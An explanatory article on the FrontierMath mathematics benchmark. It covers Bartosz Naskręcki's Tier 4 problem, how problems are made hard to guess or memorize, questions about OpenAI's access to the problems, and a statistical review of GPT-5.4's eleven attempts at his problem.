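# Bartosz Naskręcki and the FrontierMath benchmark

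## What is FrontierMath, and what did Naskręcki contribute to it?

FrontierMath is a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) that the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI uses to measure how well AI systems do mathematics. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems for the benchmark, and each has a definite answer that a computer can check. The problems fall into four tiers of difficulty, and Epoch keeps nearly all of them unpublished. In 2025, Bartosz Naskręcki, a number theorist at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, Poland, wrote one of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier.

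Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* on 8 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had worked on it by then. OpenAI supported the work financially and has access to some of the problems. Epoch wanted a new test because the best models already scored above 90% on older ones such as GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a collection of competition problems. These benchmarks were saturated, meaning that models solved nearly all the problems and their scores no longer told them apart. None of six leading models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved more than 2% of the FrontierMath problems, although Epoch gave them ample time and let them write and run code.

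Yang-Hui He, a mathematician at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences who joined the project for Tier 4, remembers a more specific trigger. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) describes FrontierMath as a direct response to the silver-medal score of Google DeepMind's systems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. (It dates the launch to December 2024, but FrontierMath launched in November.) The two explanations seem compatible, since if a machine can solve the hardest school problems, a test of its mathematics has to start above school level.

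### Tiers and answers

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. But Epoch had already called some of its problems "research-level" in the 2024 announcement, months before Tier 4 existed. The two uses of the term probably explain one of the errors in the press coverage of Naskręcki's work.

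The original version of FrontierMath had 350 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, with a base set of 300 for Tiers 1–3 and an expansion set of 50 for Tier 4. Epoch published ten problems from the base set and two from Tier 4 as samples. Unless Epoch states otherwise, its scores refer to the remaining 290 and 48 private problems, so each Tier 4 problem a model solves adds about two percentage points to its Tier 4 score. A revision on 12 June 2026 corrected or removed faulty problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the new totals as 295 for Tiers 1–3 and 43 for Tier 4.

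A model taking the test receives the problem as text, together with a tool for running short Python programs. It may reason and compute within a limit of one million tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write, but Epoch's software forces it to submit an answer at 660,000. (Until November 2025 the limit was 100,000 tokens, so the scores from the summer of 2025 come from a tighter test.) The model submits a small Python function called `answer()`, which takes no input and must return the answer within 30 seconds. The answer is often a whole number, but it can also be a matrix or an algebraic expression. A script then compares it with the known solution. A correct answer earns one point, and anything else earns nothing.

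This format makes a benchmark of several hundred hard problems practical. Research problems normally require proofs, which take experts a great deal of time to check. He points to First Proof, a separate project that tests proofs and works in batches of ten problems for this reason. FrontierMath's script checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess would earn the same point as a complete derivation. Problem writers therefore have to make the answers nearly impossible to guess, often by designing problems whose answer is a very large number.

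### Naskręcki's background

Naskręcki received his doctorate from Adam Mickiewicz University in 2014 with a number theory thesis on elliptic curves and modular forms. He has been an assistant professor there since October 2014 and has also held research posts in Bayreuth, Bristol and Warsaw. By 2025 he was also vice-dean of the Faculty of Mathematics and Computer Science. In his CV, he places his research on the arithmetic side of algebraic geometry. Roughly, he looks for whole-number or fractional solutions of polynomial equations by studying the curves and surfaces the equations define. The paper he ranks highest, written with Nuno Freitas and Michael Stoll, is about a variant of Fermat's equation with exponents 2, 3 and n.

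Much of this work is computational. He has built a large database of congruences between modular forms and contributed to the L-functions and Modular Forms Database, a public catalog that number theorists use. That experience is useful when an abstract argument has to end in an exact, checkable number.

Naskręcki's interest in AI predates his part in FrontierMath. Since 2024 he has held a university research grant on deep learning and generative techniques in mathematical research. He also offered students a project on small and medium-sized language models that solve mathematical problems. *Eksperymentalne wsparcie tworzenia nowej matematyki z wykorzystaniem metod generatywnych i uczenia maszynowego*, his Polish description of that project, lists Epoch's FrontierMath page as background reading, next to an essay from late December 2024, but does not mention any involvement by him in the benchmark.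 In the slides of his 2025 talk *Reasoning with AI*, Naskręcki (2025) gave the same reason for new benchmarks as Epoch had, that the classic ones were becoming saturated, and added that attempts to build harder ones do not always succeed.

### The Berkeley symposium

Epoch finished collecting Tier 4 problems at a two-day meeting in Berkeley, California. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* (2025) gives the dates as 17–18 May 2025. The fullest account of how participants were recruited is *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (Asok, 2025), a guest post by the mathematician Aravind Asok on a Columbia University blog. According to Asok, Epoch had first written to mathematicians offering money for problems, but many didn't find the message credible or weren't interested in the money. The symposium was meant to speed up the process. Epoch advertised it on social media and e-mailed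 some mathematicians directly. It asked some of those interested to interview with Elliot Glazer, the project's lead mathematician, and to produce a prospective problem.

Those whom Epoch accepted had homework. Epoch AI (2025) expected each of them to prepare in advance a problem that tests a model's mastery of a technique from the participant's own research. In Berkeley they would discuss its design with colleagues in neighboring fields and strengthen it against the methods that current models use. The organizers divided the participants by subject, and each subject had its own judge:

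| Subject | Judge | University |
|---|---|---|
| Number theory | Ken Ono | Virginia |
| Algebraic geometry | Ravi Vakil | Stanford |
| Topology and geometry | Sergei Gukov | Caltech |
| Analysis | Paata Ivanisvili | UC Irvine |
| Combinatorics | Igor Pak | UCLA |

The judges were to assess all the Tier 4 problems in their field, including those written before the meeting, and give an award for the best one. They were to choose it based on its originality, the depth of its solution and how long they expected it to remain unsolved by AI.

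About thirty mathematicians came to the meeting. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes them working in groups of six, which fits one group for each of five subjects. They spent much of the first day testing draft problems on existing models, chiefly OpenAI's o4-mini, which was stronger than they had expected. Ono gave it what he considered a good PhD-level problem, and it answered correctly in about ten minutes. By the end of the weekend, the magazine reported, the group had ten questions that defeated the model. The fifty problems of Tier 4 were collected over months, and the meeting was the last stage.

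Press accounts made the event sound more secretive than it was. Participants signed a non-disclosure agreement, but according to Asok it covered only information about the problems. Asok also describes the participants as a rather thin cross-section of mathematicians, most of them from California and all with some interest in AI, whereas Scientific American wrote of thirty of the world's most renowned mathematicians. Reports of the pay also differ. Asok mentions a $1,500 stipend for taking part, while the Financial Times' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* (2025) presents the same sum as what He earned by stumping the model. Scientific American gives the reward as $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve. Most likely, everyone received the stipend and the larger sum was a separate payment for an accepted problem.

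### The extent of his role

"I was invited to prepare a problem," Naskręcki told the Polish press agency PAP in an August 2025 interview, published by Science in Poland as *Polish mathematician reveals secrets behind AI test that no human could pass*. The article also describes the two days in Berkeley, where the topic groups tested their problems on AI models, refined them and discarded many. According to his university, he was one of the thirty, the only Pole among them and one of five mathematicians from Europe.

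Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* confirms that Naskręcki wrote a Tier 4 problem that a new OpenAI model solved around March 2026. No model had solved it before. In his later report on the model's attempts, *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki refers to a single problem that he submitted and places it in arithmetic algebraic geometry, his specialty. Epoch's label for the private Tier 4 set is dated 1 July 2025, so he most likely finished the problem between the spring of 2025 and the end of June.

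Some sources describe his role more broadly. The speaker biography in AI Safety Poland's *Mathematical discovery in the age of AI* (2026) calls him a co-creator of FrontierMath "in 2025", and the PAP article calls him a co-author of Tier 4. Both descriptions are fair if they mean that he is one of several dozen people who supplied problems, but they are misleading if read to mean that he helped design or launch the benchmark. That work was done by November 2024, and his curriculum vitae, whose publication list runs into 2025, does not list the 2024 paper by Glazer and colleagues that introduced FrontierMath. This omission is weak evidence by itself, since he could have supplied a problem in 2024 without becoming an author of the paper. But his biography, his interview and Epoch's post all connect him with Tier 4, and none of them mentions an earlier contribution.

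There is also no record of Naskręcki reviewing other people's problems. The five judges did the formal assessment in Berkeley, and he was not one of them. He may well have commented on drafts by colleagues in his group, since the meeting was set up for that, but nobody has reported it.

Naskręcki did one other piece of work for Epoch, separate from his reviewing for the benchmark. When xAI commissioned an assessment of its model Grok 4 in the summer of 2025, Epoch hired him and the combinatorialist Greta Panova to use the model and report their impressions. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, he praises Grok 4's searches of the mathematical literature and finds its reasoning often "full of gaps". The Berkeley circle also led to a commentary on AI and mathematical discovery that he and Ono wrote for *Nature Physics*, according to Adam Mickiewicz University's *Mathematical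 discoveries in the age of artificial intelligence*.

### Errors in the press release

Polish readers got much of their first information about Naskręcki's role from a university press release of 29 July 2025, which Research in Poland (2025) published in English. The release is best known for his remark that AI is still "like a very advanced calculator", but several of the facts given alongside that remark are wrong.

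o4-mini solved 3 of the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 (6.25%), but the university's release gave 6.3% as its score on all 350 problems, which would be 22 problems. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) had correctly reported the figure as a Tier 4 score two weeks before the release. According to Scientific American, o4-mini was already solving around a fifth of the problems in the easier tiers by April 2025. Its score on the whole benchmark would have been near 18%, about three times what the university reported.

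The release also says that systems from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI failed every problem of the highest difficulty. This was out of date for xAI, because Epoch had found in July 2025 that Grok 4 solved one Tier 4 problem, even though connection errors spoiled 8 of its 48 attempts. Wolf's list of models with a score of zero includes the older Grok-3, so the university may have used results that Epoch compiled before it tested Grok 4.

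The release cites the Fields medalists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers on how far the problems lie beyond AI, in a way that suggests they had seen Naskręcki's set, but their comments date from the launch in November 2024, before Tier 4 existed. Epoch had shown them some of the research-level problems in the original benchmark. Gowers said that these seemed to be at a different level from Olympiad problems. Tao called them extremely challenging, but he was speaking of "the near term", and he thought that a graduate student in a related field, working with an AI and algebra software, might solve them. The release also cites Igor Pak for the view that some of the problems could remain beyond AI for up to 50 years. Pak had reason to know Tier 4 at first hand because he was the combinatorics judge in Berkeley.

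## How is a problem made hard to guess or memorize?

A model could earn a point on FrontierMath without doing the mathematics if it guessed the answer or found an existing solution. Epoch wrote its rules for problem writers to prevent both, and Naskręcki's description of his own instructions in August 2025 matches them closely.

### The rules

Naskręcki told Science in Poland that the answer "was supposed to be a very large number" and that the problem had to be completely new, with no solution online. Besiroglu and colleagues had set the same conditions in 2024, specifying that anyone who skips the mathematical work should have less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly. Epoch calls such problems "guessproof". Reviewers check that each problem is guessproof and look for shortcuts that would bypass the intended reasoning.

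A large answer would do little to prevent guessing if the grading script gave credit for close answers, because models can often estimate a quantity they cannot calculate.

### A worked example

One of the public problems from Tiers 1–3 had a mistake in its statement until January 2026. According to Epoch AI, the correct answer to the problem as then stated was 281,718,171,540. Suppose a model could estimate this number to within 1%, perhaps by extrapolating from smaller cases. About 5.6 billion whole numbers lie in that range, so a random guess among them would have a one in 5.6 billion chance of being right. To have a 1% chance, the model would need the first ten of the twelve digits.

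This calculation treats every candidate as equally likely, so it overstates how hard the answer is to guess. Answers that count mathematical objects often have many small factors, and this one is a multiple of 180. Guessing only multiples of 180 would still leave 31 million candidates, far too many for guessing to work.

Large answers also help expose faulty problems. Several models had been giving the same answer to one problem, 281,718,171,540, and they could hardly have matched all twelve digits by luck. Either they were all making the same mistake or the problem was faulty. Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated from second reviews that about 1 in 20 problems contained an error, but Epoch AI reports that the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. A model that solves a faulty problem correctly can get no credit,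 because its answer must exactly match the one on file.

A small answer is much weaker evidence that a model has solved the problem. A problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad asks how many attempts a snail needs to cross a grid with hidden monsters, and the answer is 3. When Epoch AI gave Grok 4 the problem ten times, it answered 3 several times, but with a strategy that does not work. Human graders at the Olympiad would have seen this in the written proof, but FrontierMath's script would have awarded the point.

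Some quantities are naturally small, so the problem writer has to ask for them in a form that is hard to guess. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* includes an example from number theory. When the powers of 2 are divided by a prime, the remainders eventually return to 1, and so do the remainders for the powers of 3. Roughly, the problem is to find the proportion of primes for which the powers of 2 take longer to do this than the powers of 3. A model could estimate this number, which lies between 0 and 1, by testing many primes on a computer. But the required answer is the proportion multiplied by ten million and rounded down, so the model needs seven correct decimal places. Testing a million primes would give about three, and each further place takes roughly a hundred times as many primes, so theory is the only practical way to get all seven. According to the published solution, the problem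 is also original, because nobody had calculated the proportion, although earlier work implies that it is positive (if a generalization of the Riemann hypothesis is true).

### How Naskręcki built his problem

Naskręcki took his problem from his unpublished research. "It is essentially my buried scientific work," he said in the PAP interview. Unpublished work is a sensible source for a benchmark problem because the author already has a solution and a search engine cannot find it. His written solution is 13 dense pages long, and he thought that even a mathematician with a PhD would need at least a month to devise an approach.

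The length of the solution also makes the answer harder to guess. In his later analysis, Naskręcki divides the solution into seven steps that all feed into one final number. If a model got each step right four times out of five, independently of the others, it would reach the correct number only about one time in five.

Published accounts of how long he worked on the problem range from eight years to twenty. Polskie Radio's *Polish mathematician helps craft ultra-hard exam to test AI’s limits* (2025), which is based on the PAP interview, mentions expertise from 15 years of research. Naskręcki wrote on X on 5 March 2026 of a task "curated for about 20 years", and the Indian broadcaster NDTV took this to mean he had spent nearly 20 years designing it. *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem*, an article on the pro-technology website Garry's List, says he proved the specific result about eight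 years earlier in an unpublished paper.

The figures probably measure different things. Fifteen or twenty years would cover the knowledge that went into the problem, going back to Naskręcki's time as a doctoral student or earlier. Eight years would date the result to about 2018. The version in the benchmark is much newer than either, since he says the Tier 4 problems were submitted in May 2025. The eight-year figure is the least certain of the three because Garry's List does not quote him for it, but it fits his remark about buried work.

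According to the same article, he then "spiced it up" to make it as hard as possible, added deliberate stumbling blocks, and tried it on o4-mini-high, a setting of OpenAI's o4-mini that spends more effort on reasoning.

### Why the Berkeley participants discarded so many proposals

Naskręcki's trials were part of the routine at the symposium. Participants used the models in incognito mode, which Polskie Radio describes as a way to prevent memorization. They presumably relied on the models' providers not to train on such chats. Scientific American reported that participants could discuss the problems only on the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary e-mail and learn from it.

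They often rejected proposals because a model found the right track too quickly. For example, o4-mini solved a problem of Ken Ono's by spending two minutes finding and absorbing the related literature, then solving a simplified version of the question, and then the full one. A technique that takes a specialist years to master may not be much of an obstacle to a model if papers describe it well. Writers therefore needed problems in which the known technique was not enough, or in which applying it in the obvious way gave the wrong number.

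One Tier 4 problem seems to work in this second way. No model had solved it by early 2026. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the problem's author attributes this to models making a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. When he met the problem in his own research, he had to attempt the proof and found that the truth was more subtle.

Trials like this can only make a problem hard for the models that exist at the time. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he proposed a harder version, which the model also solved.

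### Correct answers without proofs

A model that submits the right twelve-digit number has almost certainly calculated something correctly, but it may not have proved that the calculation answers the question. One public sample problem illustrates the difference. It defines a sequence of whole numbers and asks for the smallest prime *p* that leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7 and for which the sequence extends to a continuous function on the *p*-adic integers, a number system built around *p*. The published solution first shows that the sequence extends this way whenever all four roots of a certain polynomial leave remainder 1 in that system. If they do, *p* must divide both 370,639,958 and 198,130,309,621, and the only prime that divides both is 9811.

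That is the correct answer, but the argument so far does not prove it. A full solution must also show that no smaller prime works in some other way. A model could skip that part, assume that the condition on the roots is the only route, factor two numbers and still be marked correct. A blind guess is unlikely to be right, even though the answer has only four digits, because there are about 200 eligible primes below 10,000. Checking the final answer exposes an unproved assumption only when the assumption is false, as in the problem whose author had found that the truth was more subtle.

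In 2025, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 solved two Tier 4 problems by Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics. He judged the solutions valid but said both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. The correct answer to Naskręcki's own problem also came from a program rather than an analytic derivation. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) raises this as a general objection to mathematical benchmarks, including FrontierMath, arguing that rules against guessing are useful but that it is not obvious how far such tests measure mathematical reasoning.

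Epoch has since built a test without this gap. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, requires models to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. The proofs must be written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The test also prevents memorization, as far as anyone can, because the conjectures had no known solutions.

### Solutions in the literature

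Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* states that web search is valid because the problems are not public, and that models may look up mathematical papers. This is a reasonable rule for a test of research ability, since mathematicians look things up all the time. But it means that a problem's novelty depends on how well its author knows the literature.

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem by another author that no model had solved before. Epoch AI found in a preliminary analysis that the model had apparently come across a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

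Secrecy could not have prevented this, because the useful material had been public for 14 years before the symposium. Naskręcki used unpublished work, which protects his problem against a search for his own proof, but a forgotten paper by someone else could still help solve it.

### OpenAI's access

OpenAI's funding of the benchmark raises a more serious worry about memorization. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems in the base set. OpenAI has their statements and solutions, except for about 50 solutions that Epoch withholds. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying for the work, and Epoch admitted that it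 should have been more open with them.

According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), Epoch and OpenAI answered the criticism by citing a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI has kept to it. Even without training on the problems, OpenAI could benefit from access to them, for instance by using them to choose between versions of a model.

Epoch drew the line more strictly for Tier 4. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch holds out both the statements and the solutions of the other 20. If OpenAI's models had memorized solutions, they should do better on the 28. Epoch has published the split for three of them:

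| Model | Solved, of OpenAI's 28 | Solved, of the held-out 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

All three did better on the problems that OpenAI did not have. Epoch calls the difference for GPT-5.4 Pro not statistically significant, which is correct at the usual 5% threshold, but only narrowly. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives about a 7% probability of a gap at least this unlikely if the model were equally good at both groups. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the probability is about 3%. These results are not independent, since the models faced the same problems and often solved the same ones. Still, the most likely explanation is that the held-out problems happen to be easier for models.

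If so, the comparison is less reassuring than it looks. Nothing in the figures suggests that OpenAI's models benefited from access, and GPT-5.4 Pro could solve at least 11 problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have. But the figures cannot rule out some benefit on the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had. The table would look the same if GPT-5.4 Pro had solved only four of those on its own and three from memory. A better check would be to compare how other companies' models score on the same two groups. If they showed the same gap, that gap would have to come from the problems.

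The base set offers a cleaner comparison in one respect, because Epoch chose at random which solutions to withhold. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the base-set problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Memorization would produce a difference in this direction, but this one is not significant either. With only 53 solutions withheld, the data are compatible with anything from a success rate about 5 percentage points lower on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had to one about 25 points higher.

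The best evidence that a model can score well on Tier 4 without its developers having access to the problems is a test of Google's system, reported in *AI co-mathematician* (2026). Epoch staff typed in the problems themselves, and the developers did not see them. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems, five more than GPT-5.4 Pro. No earlier system had solved three of those 23.

### Did OpenAI have Naskręcki's problem?

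Garry's List states that Naskręcki's problem was in the held-out set, so OpenAI could not have trained on its solution, but gives no source. Epoch's post on GPT-5.4 reports the split and the solution of his problem, but not which group the problem belongs to. Naskręcki has written that his problem will stay in the benchmark with "the other 47 undisclosed problems". Together these are all 48 private problems, including the 28 that OpenAI has, so the claim in Garry's List may come from confusing "undisclosed" with "held out".

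Without better information, the chance that his problem was held out is about 20 in 48, or 42%. Whether or not it was held out, there is some evidence against memorization, because GPT-5.4 failed in ten of its eleven runs on the problem. A model that had memorized the answer would probably have given it more often.

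## What happened when GPT-5.4 tried his problem eleven times?

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in early March 2026, solved Naskręcki's problem in one of eleven runs. Epoch AI first tested the model on Tier 4 at a high-effort setting called "xhigh". It then ran the whole tier ten more times to get a pass@10 score, which is the share of problems a model solves in at least one of ten runs. The success came in one of those ten, and the other run is presumably the original test. Each run started with no memory of the others.

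Epoch gave Naskręcki reports on the runs, and he wrote an analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He left out anything that might give the solution away, and Epoch approved the analysis for publication. In a post on X that Garry's List reproduces, he called it a "semi-automatic summary" and a very basic overview of the data, and several of its averages are wrong.

### The problem and its seven steps

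The problem asks for the exact value of a sum over a family of algebraic objects. Naskręcki has not disclosed what the objects are, but they might be curves or surfaces, since the problem belongs to arithmetic algebraic geometry. He describes the seven steps of his solution, S1 to S7, only by their role. The counts below come from his table of how far each run got with each step.

| Step | What the solver has to do | Runs that found it fully | Partly | Not at all |
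|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Find a simpler, lower-dimensional structure in the problem | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| S2 | Calculate a key number that characterizes the objects | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| S3 | Recognize that the objects belong to a special class | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| S4 | Derive explicit auxiliary objects from them | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| S5 | Write the count in terms of the auxiliary objects | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| S6 | Determine which subsets meet the problem's conditions | 3 | 4 | 4 |
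| S7 | Use a symmetry to simplify the final sum | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Naskręcki calls S7 a "global cancellation". A textbook example, unrelated to his problem, shows how such a cancellation can work. When only remainders after division by 5 matter, y² = x³ + x has three solutions (x, y) and 2y² = x³ + x has seven, for a total of ten.

You can get ten without counting the solutions of either equation. For each of the five possible values of x, the right-hand side is zero, a nonzero square or a non-square. If it is zero, each equation has one solution. If it is a nonzero square, the equation with y² has two solutions and the other has none. If it is a non-square, the reverse holds. Every x therefore contributes two solutions, for a total of 2 × 5 = 10. The same argument works for any larger prime, with a suitable non-square replacing the 2 in the other equation, even when counting solutions one by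 one could be impractical.

### Where the runs stopped

In all eleven runs, GPT-5.4 used the first 20–30% of its tokens to recognize an algebraic structure, calculate a key quantity, count small cases by brute force and work out how two natural ways of counting solutions are related. The runs then diverged, and most made only partial progress from S3 onward.

Naskręcki identifies S7 as the bottleneck because only the successful run found it fully. The same is true of S3 and S5, but S7 stands out because nine runs missed it altogether, whereas seven of the ten failed runs had at least a partial idea of S3. He also writes that the attempts collectively cover most of the solution. The ten failed runs together found four of the seven steps in full (S1, S2, S4 and S6). Run 9, the best of them, found all four by itself, along with parts of S3 and S5.

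The same run found S3, S5 and S7, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. If each had turned up in one random run out of eleven, independently of the others, there would have been a 1 in 121 chance of all three landing in the same run. One of them probably led to the other two. This fits Naskręcki's remark on X that only one run reached "a critical conclusion that enabled the entire solution". He doesn't say which conclusion he meant, but S3 seems at least as likely as S7, since it comes earlier and the later steps appear to build on it.

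Naskręcki and Claude Code may also have marked the successful run more generously because they knew it had the right answer. They gave it full marks for all seven steps, but according to Garry's List, Naskręcki said that it used "one very nice summation trick" to avoid the most advanced machinery, so it may not contain every step of the official solution. Naskręcki does not explain how they assigned the marks.

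### Programs, estimates and zeros

The Python function that a model submits can either calculate an answer or return a fixed number. In six of the eleven runs, GPT-5.4 submitted a function that calculates the answer, and one of the six was correct. In three runs it submitted an estimate, and in two it submitted zero.

The three estimates were too high by 6.8%, 6.5% and 6.4%. The model had extrapolated them from small cases, and Naskręcki suspects that it misjudged how many objects satisfy the conditions in the same way each time. The estimates lay within about 0.4% of one another, so the common practice of trusting an answer when several runs agree would have misled a user here.

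How close an answer came is also a poor measure of how much the model understood. Naskręcki lists run 10's estimate as the closest wrong answer, yet that run found only parts of S1 and S2. Run 9 completed four steps but ended up further from the correct answer, if his comparison includes the failed programs.

In the two runs that answered zero, the model wrongly concluded that no objects meet the conditions because one component of the answer vanishes. In the example with remainders modulo 5, the numbers of solutions differ from 5 by −2 and +2. Those differences cancel, but there are still ten solutions. Run 3, which submitted one of the zeros, was also the only failed run to find part of S7, so the model may have found a real cancellation and misinterpreted it.

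Even in the successful run, the model called its answer "our best guess" and said it was not fully confident. This doubt was reasonable because it had not run its program for the parameter value in the problem. Naskręcki says it could not do so within the session. This is puzzling, because Epoch AI gives Python tool calls the same time limit as the final function, so a program fast enough for the grader should have been fast enough for the tool. Perhaps the model had too few tokens left, or wrongly estimated that the calculation would take too long.

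The model expressed similar doubts in all ten failed runs. Someone without the answer key could not have used its stated confidence to identify the correct program. Checking the six programs against brute-force counts for small cases would have been more useful, although a program can pass this check and still fail on the full problem.

### Errors in the report's scores

Naskręcki scores each run out of 7, with one point for a step found fully and half a point for a step found partly. By that rule, the marks in his table give the ten failed runs a mean of 2.9, but the report gives 2.2. In run 4, for example, GPT-5.4 found two steps fully and four partly, which should earn 4 points, but the printed score is 3.

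The printed scores exactly fit a different rule, which gives a quarter point for each partial discovery and rounds the total to the nearest half point, with ties rounded up. So the scores may be as intended, and the error may be in the stated rule. The order of the runs is the same either way.

Some of the averages are wrong even if the printed scores are right:

| Runs | Mean stated in the report | Mean of the printed scores | Mean by the stated rule |
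|---|---|---|---|
| Ten failed runs | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Six programs | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Three estimates | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Two zeros | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| All eleven | 2.68 | 2.64 | 3.27 |

The mean of 3.4 given for the programs excludes the successful run, although the report counts that run among the six. The 0.5 given for the zeros is the score of run 2 alone, and run 3 scored 2.5.

A more serious problem is that Naskręcki's own table doesn't support the report's conclusion that "depth beats breadth". He describes runs 2, 8 and 10 as exploring many strategies superficially, and runs 4, 5, 7 and 9 as pursuing a few in depth. But in the table, the first group used 1.7 strategies on average and the second used 2.8. If anything, the runs that tried more strategies did better.

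None of these errors affects the count of one correct answer in eleven runs, which agrees with Epoch's account.

### Did writing programs help the model reason?

The report also concludes that writing code, even incorrect code, appears to force more rigorous reasoning. Its evidence is that runs that submitted programs scored 5.7 times as high as runs that did not. That ratio omits the successful run from one group and run 3 from the other. With both included, the ratio is 4 using the printed scores and about 2.9 using the stated scoring rule.

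A large difference remains, but the causation may run the other way. A program that calculates the sum needs a formula for the count, which step S5 supplies. All six runs that submitted programs found S5 at least in part, and none of the other five did. The model may have written a program only when it had worked out enough to have something to program, and otherwise given an estimate or a zero.

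Both effects could be real. Naskręcki's explanation is plausible, because even a half-finished program can expose a gap in a vague argument. The transcripts might show whether the partial formula usually came before or after the code. A better test would be to tell the model to start programming early in a randomly chosen half of a new set of runs, and compare how many steps it finds in each half.

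### What one success in eleven supports

GPT-5.4 solved the problem in one of eleven runs, a success rate of about 9%, but eleven runs are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 41%. A true rate outside that range would make exactly one success in eleven runs unlikely. The model could therefore solve the problem almost never, or as often as two times in five.

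If GPT-5.4's true success rate on the problem is exactly 1 in 11, the chance of at least one success in eleven runs is 1 − (10/11)^11, or about 65%. If Epoch had repeated the experiment, there would have been about one chance in three of no successes. Epoch would need 32 runs for a 95% chance of at least one.

This also complicates comparisons with earlier models, none of which had solved the problem. A model with a 9% success rate fails 91% of its runs on average, so one or two failures by an earlier model are weak evidence that it was worse at this problem.

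The true rate is probably below 9%. People discuss Naskręcki's problem because the model solved it, and picking a problem for that reason tends to exaggerate how often the model can solve it. By Epoch AI's count, models had solved 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems after these tests, including two that no model had solved before. One was Naskręcki's, and the other was the problem that GPT-5.4 Pro solved with the apparent help of a 2011 preprint. Excluding the preprint problem, 29 problems were unsolved before these tests. Ten runs on each make 290 attempts, and only one succeeded. If a 9% success rate were typical of these problems, about 26 attempts would have succeeded.

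A single success is still informative, since the right answer is almost impossible to guess. Repetition alone does not solve hard problems. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), running GPT-5 32 times on Tiers 1–3 raised the share of problems solved at least once from 29% to 46%, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Epoch then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

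### "My personal move 37"

"It finally happened-my personal move 37 or more," Naskręcki wrote on X on 5 March 2026, in a post quoted by NDTV. He called the solution "very nice, clean" and almost human. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played move 37 in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder and then proved decisive, as TBPN Digest's *GPT-5.4 lands with strong early reviews* (2026) explains. The comparison is loose, since AlphaGo's move is famous for looking wrong to human players and Naskręcki admired a solution that looked almost human.

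He already had a solution, so GPT-5.4 had not solved an open problem, though the summary in TBPN Digest might suggest that it had. He was impressed that a model could reach the same answer and, in his words, understand his idea "on par with the top experts in the field". He assessed the mathematics as well as the number, which the grading script cannot do. According to Garry's List, he used GPT-5.4 on the same day to test another idea, and it found a counterexample that he thought would have taken him months.

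He was more cautious in his next post. The model had tried a slightly different tactic in each run and only one had worked, which he took to show "how fragile the reasoning of LLMs [large language models] still is". He wrote that a solution to a very complicated problem might mark the limit of what a model can do occasionally, not what it can do in every run. But in his experience, such "early birds" come before a radical improvement in the next versions.

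The chain of seven steps may explain this. Epoch AI uses a rough model in which steps are independent and equally hard. Under that model, a success rate of 1 in 11 corresponds to about 71% per step. Raising the per-step rate to 90% would bring the overall rate to 48%, and 95% would bring it to 70%, so a moderate improvement on each step can turn a rare success into a fairly reliable one. Naskręcki's steps were far from equally hard, so for his problem the improvement would have to come mostly at S3, S5 and S7.

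Earlier Tier 4 results also suggest that once one model has solved a problem, the next is likely to be able to solve it too. Models had solved 13 of the 48 problems at least once before Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro around January 2026. In a single run, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 but only 4 of the other 35. Some of the 13 may already have been easy for earlier models, so these results don't show what usually follows a success as rare as the one on Naskręcki's problem.

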